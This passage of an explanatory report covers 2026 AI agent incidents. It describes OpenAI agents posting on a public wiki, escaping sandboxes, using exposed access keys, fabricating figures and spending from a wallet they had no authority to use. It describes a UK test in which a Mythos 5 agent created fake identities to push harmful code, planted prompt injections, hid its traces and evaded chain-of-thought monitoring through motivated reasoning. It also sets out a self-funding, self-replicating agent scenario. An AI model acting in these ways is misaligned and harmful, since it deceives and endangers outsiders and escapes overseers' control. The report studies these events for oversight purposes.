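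The case provides less evidence on whether impossible tasks are to blame. A tight time limit can make an easy question impossible, and outsiders don't know how many of the lookups the agents could have finished honestly. The agents also had an obvious use for shared answers, so there is no need to assume a general urge to form groups.

Unlike the message board in the July attack, DseWiki belonged to people with no connection to OpenAI. Its moderator spent part of June cleaning up after the agents. OpenAI had not identified itself, so the moderator had no way to ask it to stop them. The damage was small because almost nobody used the site. The same week of edits on a busy wiki could have buried other people's work.

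### What OpenAI knew and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 21–22 | Visitors from OpenAI's network view the wiki, and the agents stop posting |
| July 9–13 | Other OpenAI agents prepare and carry out the attack on Hugging Face |
| August 10 | Members of Congress ask OpenAI how often its models have reached the internet without permission |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report on the attack, which leaves out the wiki |
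| August 31 | OpenAI replies to Congress without describing the wiki |
| September 4 | The four researchers and Reuters publish their findings |
| September 5 | OpenAI confirms the episode |

The visits suggest that someone at OpenAI knew about the episode in June. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter only that officials had learned of it "weeks ago", so the news may have taken longer to reach senior staff. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that when OpenAI confirmed the episode, it did not answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited to disclose it.

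OpenAI's main defence is that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in the August report. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that OpenAI also put the two events in different categories. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, with a victim to notify and an established procedure to follow. It treated the wiki as an example of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and says the industry has no clear standard for reporting such examples.

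There is indeed no standard, and even European reporting rules don't clearly cover a case like this. The argument about scope is weaker, because OpenAI had already described earlier incidents from training to explain the July attack. Its agents had also spent May and June leaving each other messages on a public website, which was surely relevant background too.

OpenAI's reply to Congress is harder to defend, because members had asked about unauthorised internet access in general. Mowshowitz calls the reply a cover-up. But OpenAI did mention "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, which Representative Greg Casar (2026) quotes in a follow-up letter. The company would not describe these activities or say how many there were, so Congress could not tell from the reply what had happened.

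Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that attempts inside OpenAI to widen the investigation met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that executives pressured employees to keep quiet, but attributes this to the Reuters story, which does not quite say so.

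Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. Publicity in June might have led OpenAI to tighten its tests. But OpenAI's staff found agents using the internal message board on June 27 and let the hacking test continue, so a lack of information was not the only problem.

Outside investigators could not have supplied the missing information on their own. David Krueger told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine, because their access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". He wants dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they need.

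### OpenAI's new procedure

On September 16 OpenAI announced how it would report misalignment in future. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, take it to senior leaders. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. The DseWiki episode might well have been treated as complex, because it involved someone else's website.

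OpenAI disclosed six other incidents at the same time, the oldest from the previous October. In one, a model that could not find a company's earnings figures searched for other people's access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and finally made the figures up. In another, models uploaded data and an image to public file-sharing sites without asking the user. One of the six, the use of OpenAI's internal software service as a message board, was already public.

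The procedure is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases count. It is still a clear improvement, since outsiders can now hold the company to a deadline.

### More websites

Within hours of the wiki report, volunteers were finding other sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. His group, Swarmchasers, found probable agent activity on at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts. Much of the activity was unconfirmed, and volunteers had not linked most of the sites to any company.

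Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes some of the better-documented cases:

- On a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, agents made almost 30 edits between May and July to help one another with tasks.
- On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.
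- Agents found access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get crime statistics from an FBI site. The statistics were public, and the agents had only got around limits on automated use.
- Agents' requests to Vanderbilt University's website left one person's access key in a log that anyone could read.

These counts overlap, so 12 and 14 can't be added together. The findings also differ in seriousness. Taking a key that someone forgot to protect is worse than leaving a note on an abandoned page, even if the data it unlocks are public.

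More serious cases followed later in September. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On September 26 Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that the total could grow much larger. The number comes from unnamed sources. It covers cases in which a model did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting past safeguards, escaping a sandbox, creating a message board or trying to avoid a monitor.

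This very broad definition includes failed and successful attempts, in both internal tests and real use. In some of the tests, staff were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Mills gives no breakdown, so the total doesn't show how many incidents happened outside a test. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The DseWiki episode could be one incident, 3,700 if each name counts, or 18,000 if each post does.

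Mills does not say how many of the incidents caused harm. Her sources said that most "are not known to have caused real-world harm", so some of the others may have. The companies were still investigating, so they could also find harm from incidents in that majority. The moderator of DseWiki was dealing with the agents' posts months before the public knew whose they were.

A large total is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. In one set of Anthropic's tests, designed so that the model could not finish the task without escaping its sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such tests would produce 15,000 attempts even if no agent reached the outside world. The sources told Mills that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, though most presumably give the model less reason to escape.

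The total is therefore good evidence that misbehaviour is common enough to need routine monitoring, but it can't show how dangerous agents are in everyday use. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many incidents happened in real use, how many tasks the agents carried out and how much harm resulted.

### What outsiders can see

People outside AI companies learn about incidents mainly from company reports and from traces that agents leave in public, and both give a distorted picture.

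Counting incidents from company reports makes the most open companies look the worst. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases that METR found in public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other companies' agents never do. A company that cares about its reputation may notice that it would look better if it published less.

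Careless agents are more likely to be discovered through public traces. The four researchers could find the DseWiki posts because the agents wrote thousands of them, often under names that mentioned OpenAI, and because the wiki kept a history of deleted pages. Agents that left a few messages under ordinary names, or used a private service, would be much harder to find. If fewer cases are discovered in public as agents become more capable, that could be because the agents are behaving better or because they have become more effective at hiding their activity.

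Members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic how often in the past year their internal models had acted outside their permitted limits. Neither gave a number, according to Rep. Greg Casar's letter and his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The companies may not know, since OpenAI did not disclose some October incidents until the following September. If they don't, they are poorly placed to estimate how often their agents will exceed their limits when deployed to millions of customers.

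## The British government test in which agents deceived strangers

OpenAI had tried to keep its agents from acting on the internet at all, and never meant them to attack Hugging Face or post on DseWiki. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, deliberately gave agents open internet access. One of these agents invented several people and used them to press a real software developer to accept harmful code.

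AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes a test on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to break into. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. The institute turned off the developers' hacking filters and ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
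| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The 19 actions went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Most were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

### Invented colleagues

That agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for projects related to the theme of the exercise. It chose one and tried to add harmful code to it. This supply-chain attack could work only if someone approved the change, so the agent researched the people who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to argue for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

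The agent also sent messages and files directly to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code. It left prompt injections on GitHub for other people's coding assistants to read. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, the model refrained from some more extensive hacking.

In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents taking the test could use it, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. It later added instructions for working together, and subsequent agents found and used this material. The institute had run its agents separately, but they still connected through a public website, as OpenAI's agents had on DseWiki.

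### Who stopped it

A human maintainer spotted the harmful code and refused to approve it, despite pressure from the fake accounts. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. Neither had agreed to take part in a government test.

The activity began on July 25, but the institute didn't notice it until the morning of July 28, when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, so an agent that used only its ordinary internet connection might have gone undetected for longer.

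AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects and it had to help GitHub remove what the agents had left behind. It concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A busier maintainer might have approved the change, and the messages to AI coding tools could have bypassed human suspicion altogether.

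### What the institute got wrong

The task was hard, and a mistake in the instructions made it harder. In some runs, the wording led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. This situation resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's hacking test, and it probably had a similar effect. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to succeed as intended.

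The institute had given agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because on July 21, four days before the trouble started, it published that models had cheated in all of its hacking tests.

Turning off the filters removed a safeguard that might have blocked the harmful code. Because nobody was monitoring the agents live, the security team found the problem only through its general checks on network traffic. The agents also had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI says this had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Human security testers are normally given written limits on what to attack, however well behaved they are, so this seems the easiest of the mistakes to avoid.

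This incident is unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise powerful models, since the institute sells no models and was admitting to serious mistakes of its own. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that some commentators wondered whether incidents like these were such stunts.

### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

In August the institute could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, the agent wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." But it still treated the developers as part of the exercise and called them "personas".

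The institute's follow-up investigation weakens the explanation that the agents mistook real people for fictional ones. Such a mistake is possible because hacking exercises can include fictional companies and staff. If they did make this mistake, the incident is less alarming, because an agent that attacks someone it believes is fictional has not chosen to hurt anyone.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. When the record of a task grows too long for the model, the program running the agent replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers started from the summary made just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating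 that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. In some trials they let the model continue the task, and in others they asked it about the situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", which stopped the attacks in all but 3 of 25 trials. An explicit prohibition would therefore probably have helped in July, but it would not have been reliable.

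Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fictional. Most often it cited a file in the project written for Anthropic's coding agent, though many real programmers have such a file. It sometimes argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes what it is trying to prove. It even took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. The researchers found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. Less capable Anthropic models made such errors less often, so lack of ability does not explain them.

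Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to check this. They also had to rely on what the model wrote about itself. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which assessed the incident separately, also considered the behaviour severe.

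So the agent had probably not concluded that the maintainer was real when it attacked. But it had good evidence that he or she was, and the same model could reach that conclusion when asked. This is a problem for tests that consist of questions, because Mythos 5 could have answered correctly and still carried out the attack. It also weakens chain-of-thought monitoring, because a monitor that reads "this person is simulated" may accept that as an excuse. Anthropic concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar case for this reason.

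### The same attack by other models

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and offered an opportunity to attack someone outside the exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

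| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
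| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because obstacles such as blocks on automated sign-ups stopped it. A more capable model that was just as willing to try would get further. Greater capability may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, which would be very good news if better training were the cause. But they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better alignment, and the question does not seem answerable from their data.

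In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were made up, so it might behave better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 also said its targets were simulated when they were real people, so the researchers advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says it is in a simulation.

### How this differs from the OpenAI incident

The institute's agents already had permission to use the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get past their isolation before they could attack Hugging Face. None of the institute's agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, so a stronger sandbox would have made no difference unless it also limited what they could do online. The British case is therefore more relevant to personal agents, which also have internet access.

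OpenAI's agents aimed their deception mostly at an imagined scorer, while the Mythos 5 agent lied to people and altered what it had written when one of them became suspicious. It did most of this alone, so pressure from hundreds of other agents on a message board can't explain it.

The institute handled the aftermath better than OpenAI did. Its own staff detected the problem, and it told the public a week later.

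### Why 10 in 122 is not a rate for ordinary use

Agents targeted strangers in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other five models. The average therefore depends heavily on which models the institute ran, and is not a general rate for AI agents.

In all 122 runs, agents attempted the same kind of hacking challenge with the filters off. Most people give agents much easier and more innocent tasks. The runs were also not independent, because some agents used accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left. A different set-up can also change the figure a lot. In simulation, for example, the figure for Mythos 5 was 60%, although that test also counted different behaviour.

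A rough calculation shows that 8% would be an implausible rate for everyday use. If the roughly 2.5 million people who use Muse daily each gave it one task a day, and 8% of those tasks led to something similar, there would be about 200,000 cases a day, and people would have noticed them.

The test also can't show that such behavior is rare enough in everyday use for millions of agents to be deployed safely. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and stresses that the models it tested are not commercially available in that configuration. But it warns that capable agents may do harm in internal research or other settings where users have privileged access.

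### What the institute changed

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes it promised in August and could resume most testing. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which is no longer the default for hacking tests, and the institute has tighter controls on what agents can reach. It also monitors tests as they run so it can flag or block actions that go too far.

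It also promised to design tests assuming that a capable model may exceed its limits, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. These checks will not catch everything. In the network test whose results it published in December, a set-up error still gave the model a head start.

Other testers could easily adopt most of these changes, but tighter internet controls can make a test less realistic. Real attackers can use the whole internet, so an agent with restricted access may look less dangerous than it is. The institute therefore has to accept a less realistic test or build convincing copies of the websites an attacker would use, and GPT-6 Astra's suspicions suggest that convincing copies are getting harder to build.

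In August the institute said it planned an outside review by METR. The review was still pending when Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that the institute was sharing transcripts with METR, and the institute had not listed it among its publications by mid-November. METR has also agreed to investigate four incidents in Anthropic's own hacking tests, which Anthropic treats as a separate matter. Until the review of the British case appears, the detailed accounts of what went wrong come from the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model.

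## The scenario of agents that earn money and copy themselves

The agents in the OpenAI and British incidents ran on computers that somebody else paid for. A 2026 forum post, *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, describes what might happen once agents can pay for their own. In its scenario, an agent built on an open-weight model has full internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. On average, it earns slightly more than its computing costs. According to the post, such an agent would need a model only a little better than the best commercial ones of the time, mainly at completing long tasks reliably and setting its own goals.

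If such an agent earned a higher return than the stock market, people would have a strong reason to launch huge numbers of them. Some agents would have no legal or ethical limits, because scams and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) may earn more than honest work. States and terrorist groups could direct self-funding agents against an enemy. The agents might then cooperate, compete and form automated businesses that beat human ones.

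The author personally estimated about a 35% chance of something "vaguely like this" happening in the next few years, but the word "vaguely" will make the estimate hard to score. One commenter made a forecast that is easier to check, predicting that an LLM agent that copies itself without human help will appear outside the laboratory by July 2027.

| Step in the scenario | Observed so far |
|---|---|
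| An agent earns more than it costs to run | In simulations, but there is no well-documented case lasting months without human support |
| People launch many such agents for profit | One founder says that thousands are running |
| Criminals use agents | Yes, though people set the tasks |
| Agents copy themselves to new machines without help | Only in tests, most of them simplified |
| The agents that spread best come to outnumber the rest | No |

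### When an agent pays for itself

An earlier forum post, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, starts with an engineer who gives a coding agent $50 and walks away. The agent earns $40 by building a web page, which leaves it with $90 minus the cost of running the model. To keep running, it has to keep covering its costs, including on days when jobs go wrong.

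Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, turn this into a condition. An agent funds itself if its expected income at least covers the cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and retries. Their formula leaves out what the agent loses when a website bans it or someone seizes its money. With those losses included, the daily profit is:

profit = R − C − F − qS

Here R is income, C is the cost of computing and tools, and F is the cost of failed jobs. The last term covers losses from shutdowns, where q is the chance that defenders shut the agent down that day and S is the money it loses if they do.

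The figures in this example are invented. An agent attempts five $20 jobs a day and clients accept 40% of them, so R is $40. Computing and tools cost $22. Each of the three rejected jobs costs another $3 in retries and disputes, so F is $9. The agent holds $200 and has a 2% chance each day of losing it all, which costs $4 a day on average. The profit is:

40 − 22 − 9 − 4 = $5 a day

This margin is thin. If clients accepted 35% of the jobs instead of 40%, the agent would lose 75 cents a day. But even a very small profit can interest an investor. A return of 10% a year on $200 is about five cents a day, though most people would want more for the risk. A state that wanted to harm an enemy might accept a loss.

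### Whether agents can make money yet

Agents have done badly at running real shops. An AI-run store in San Francisco had made only $2,000 in revenue by spring 2026, according to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*. Backlund, one of the people behind the store, said the agent could do each task but might lack some strategic ability needed to make a profit. Anthropic also let a single agent run a shop, and gave it an AI manager after the shop failed financially.

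Newer models do better in simulations, but their results vary widely. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran an online business, each starting with the same amount of money. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished with 1,264 times as much as the worst. Ten of the 90 runs ended in insolvency, including six by commercial models. The best open-weight model came fifth, and another, Qwen3.7-Max, finished with between $6,290 and $358,790 depending on the run. Such swings could ruin an agent that has only its own savings, but they matter much less to someone who launches hundreds of agents and needs them to make a profit only on average.

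*RetailBench* (2026) tested how long models could keep a simulated shop open, and reported each model's best run. Only GPT-5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted to the end, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about three times as many tokens. No model reached a fifth of the net worth that a near-ideal strategy achieved.

Agents may do better at freelance work than at running shops. Claude Fable 5.2 scores far higher on the Remote Labor Index than the best agent that Qu and colleagues cited. But the index does not measure whether the work earns more than it costs to do, and real clients might refuse to hire an anonymous agent. Fable is also a commercial model, so Anthropic can cut off access to it. However, an open-weight equivalent may be available soon, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind commercial ones in 2025.

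Models that are now old could already come close to breaking even through crime. Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* quotes the results of a simulated test in which models looked for flaws in 2,849 programs that handle cryptocurrency. They found flaws worth $3,694, and GPT-5's fees came to $3,476, which leaves $218, or about 6%, before other costs.

The most direct attempt to build a self-funding agent is Automaton, an open-source program from Conway Research. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* quotes its slogan, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Automaton's founder, Sigil Wen, said in February 2026 that thousands of the agents were running and trying to earn money from prediction markets and online software. He also said they used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes, but he gave no figure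 for how many cover their costs.

### From one agent to many

Qu and colleagues add a second condition for an agent that copies itself. Its copies can survive as a group if they set up new copies faster than people shut down existing ones.

In the worked example, suppose a copy costs $200 to set up. Each agent saves $9 a day before shutdown losses, which is 4.5% of the cost of a copy. About 2% of agents are shut down each day, so the total grows by 2.5% a day and doubles every four weeks. At that rate, one agent would become about 8,000 within a year. The growth rate is also the daily profit after shutdown losses, $5, divided by the $200 set-up cost, so in this simple model any agent that makes a profit can multiply.

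Models have been getting better at the separate skills involved. AISI tested them on 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power and passing identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves to a new machine and staying there.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports the most recent test, which used small models that could run on cheap household devices. These models can already do many of the steps of self-replication but make mistakes when they have to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

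Zhou and Freeman expect such an agent to spread slowly, doubling over days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Zhou and Freeman treat their results as an upper limit because their test devices lacked a basic protection.

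These devices would be too slow to support much of a business. Saxton reports that a mid-sized model running across 15 cheap TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. A single freelance job can use far more than that. An agent on stolen household devices would pay almost nothing for computing, but it would also earn very little unless it found work that needed very few tokens.

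Laboratory work such as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has shown that AI agents can spread from one machine to another as computer worms, at least against simple targets. The most capable models may need specialised equipment, which is harder to take over unnoticed. A rogue deployment inside an AI company would avoid this problem, because the company already has the equipment and pays for it. METR studied that risk in 2026 and expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, as Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

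### Selection for agents that spread

A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argued that natural selection would undermine alignment once agents could change and copy themselves, much as cancer eventually escapes the body's defences. Suppose one version of the agent in the worked example spends $1 a day checking that its jobs are legal, and another skips the check. The careful version makes $5 and grows by 2.5% a day, while the careless one makes $6 and grows by 3%. If they start in equal numbers, the careless agents outnumber the careful ones by about six to one after a year, even if no agent wants to survive.

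Selection needs differences that pass from one copy to the next, and software normally copies itself exactly. Copies of one open-weight model all have the same parameters, but their instructions, tools and memories could differ. Experiments by Das and colleagues showed that a bad goal can pass to a later agent through saved notes. People would also add differences by adjusting the agents that earned the most and launching more of them.

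Which agents spread would depend on who controls the money. If owners collect it and choose which agents to copy, the most profitable agents spread. Selection favours the agents that copy themselves fastest, whether or not anyone benefits, if agents keep the money and make their own copies. Qu and colleagues expect developers to start by taking a share of the agents' income. When all the copies share one wallet, the developer can also stop them by withdrawing the money.

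Selection for profit would still be dangerous. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told to maximise income may turn to spam, phishing or other crimes if these pay better, even if its developer meant it to be honest. They think alignment training would make this much less likely but could not rule it out. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove that training.

So far, selection among self-funding agents is only a theory. A project called Spore.fun lets agents reproduce and compete, but Qu and colleagues note that most projects of this kind have one source of income, usually issuing "meme coins" (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes). That income depends on people's attention, so a thousand copies of an agent are unlikely to earn a thousand times as much as one.

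### How competition shrinks the profit

Freelance work has a similar limit. Suppose clients spend $400,000 a day on the kind of job in the worked example, enough for 10,000 agents to earn $40 each. If more agents join and total spending stays the same, each one earns less. Suppose also that a company buys computing in bulk and can therefore run the same agent for $25 a day, compared with $35 for an independent one.

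| Agents in the market | Daily income per agent | Independent agent's profit | Company agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $40 | $5 | $15 |
| 11,429 | $35 | $0 | $10 |
| 16,000 | $25 | −$10 | $0 |

Independent agents stop multiplying when there are about 11,400 agents in the market. Companies can keep adding agents until there are 16,000, and by then every independent agent is losing $10 a day. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* made the same argument, that any firm can start a new AI worker for less than an independent agent pays to keep running. Cheaper computing would not help the independent agents much, because companies would get it too.

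This reply is convincing for legal work, though cheap agents might attract new customers and leave room for more agents. The reply would fail if the agent stole its computing power. Without the $22 computing bill, the independent agent in the example would cost $13 a day, about half as much as the company's agent. It would probably lose some of that advantage because it would be slower and the machines' owners would have a reason to hunt for it.

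The same commenter expected cartels and hostile intelligence agencies to outcompete independent agents for illegal work as well, because these groups can also run agents more cheaply. That seems plausible, since people directed the large criminal uses of agents seen so far. Victims lose just as much to a gang's agent as to an independent one, but police can at least arrest the people running the gang's agent.

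Another commenter suggested building a private AI system to take all the easy ways of making money online before rogue agents could. The main problem, as the commenter acknowledged, is that even a large number of honest businesses would not use up the opportunities for fraud.

### Wallets, hosts and shutdown

Banks want to know who owns an account, but whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it, and a program can hold that key. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that this could create serious new kinds of harm.

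At least one agent has already used a wallet without permission. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model updating a cryptocurrency app needed to pay fees on a test network. When it failed to get free test coins, it paid from a wallet it had no authority to use. The coins had little real value, and the model used them to finish its task, not to keep itself running.

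Juels also co-edited a June 2026 review from IC3, an academic consortium that studies cryptocurrency. The review, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents" that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its sandbox and copy itself. If such an agent did harm, no platform operator could suspend it or reverse its payments.

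Yet the review also rejects the popular claim that a wallet makes an agent independent. Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026) explains that a wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person but does not protect it from being shut down. These positions are compatible because a wallet removes the bank as a place to stop the agent, but the agent still needs a computer, a model and sellers who will take its money.

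An agent's money can also be frozen. Agents mostly pay with stablecoins, digital coins tied to the value of the dollar. Allen and colleagues point out that the issuers Circle and Tether can freeze these coins and do so to enforce sanctions. An agent could hold a currency that has no issuer, but the currency's value would fluctuate. For the agent in the worked example, a 2.5% fall would wipe out a day's profit.

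Defenders would not have to find every agent. In the example, the agents stop multiplying if defenders shut down more than 4.5% of them each day, though that threshold would rise to 9% if each agent saved $18 a day instead of $9. Companies that rent out computers could help by checking customers' identities, which Allen and colleagues say models have had particular difficulty getting past. Defenders can also use their own agents to find security flaws and watch for unusual purchases of computing power.

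Qu and colleagues reply that cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but can't prevent them entirely. This is probably true, but the forum scenario depends on huge numbers of agents. Qu and colleagues also argue that a few agents could still do a lot of damage, as early computer viruses did. That is a good reason to prepare for them, but it is a smaller danger than the one in the forum scenario.

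Allen and colleagues suggest building limits into the payment system, such as spending caps and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when its spending looks abnormal. These should help with agents whose owners accept them. Someone launching a fraud agent would choose a wallet without them, so defenders would have to rely on the businesses that the agent buys from. But an agent running on hijacked household devices buys almost nothing, and few owners check what a device such as a TV box is doing.

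## Millions of personal agents: Moltbook, Muse and Dots

Nearly all AI agents in use today have an owner to answer to, which self-funding agents would not. But these owners can't see what happens when millions of agents read the same pages, compete for the same goods and deal with one another. The public first saw this on a large scale in late January 2026 with Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post, comment and vote.

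### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook's own count had passed 1.6 million registered agents by February 5, according to Fortune (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later put the number at more than two million. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database contained 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per person. Nothing limited how many agents one person could register, so anyone could have added millions with a short program. The number of registrations is therefore almost useless as a measure of how many agents were active.

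Some of the "agents" on Moltbook may have been people. Wiz found that a person could post as an agent by sending the site a simple web request, and nobody could tell afterwards which posts came from people. This is a problem for research on Moltbook, including studies that treat every participant as an AI.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to use timing to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from posts that people prompted. An agent run by a scheduler tends to post at regular intervals, and a person prompting it disrupts that pattern. The posts about AI consciousness that made Moltbook famous came from agents that showed clear signs of human involvement. Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote a particular post, but it makes the popular story that the agents were becoming conscious together much harder to believe.

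An agent that acts without being prompted is still following someone's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's opinions, style and favourite topics, and compares the result to a programmable persona. Some owners leave their agents more freedom than others.

The agents also interacted little with each other. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that when one autonomous agent commented on another's post, the other almost never commented on its posts in return. Such exchanges were 23 times rarer than on human social networks. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) concludes that the site worked more like a noticeboard than a community. These findings should somewhat reassure anyone who feared a collective intelligence, but they don't show much about how agents behave when they have a reason to cooperate. Agents on Moltbook had no shared task, whereas OpenAI's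 test agents built a busy message board within hours because other agents' discoveries could help them finish their tasks.

### What the security failure exposed

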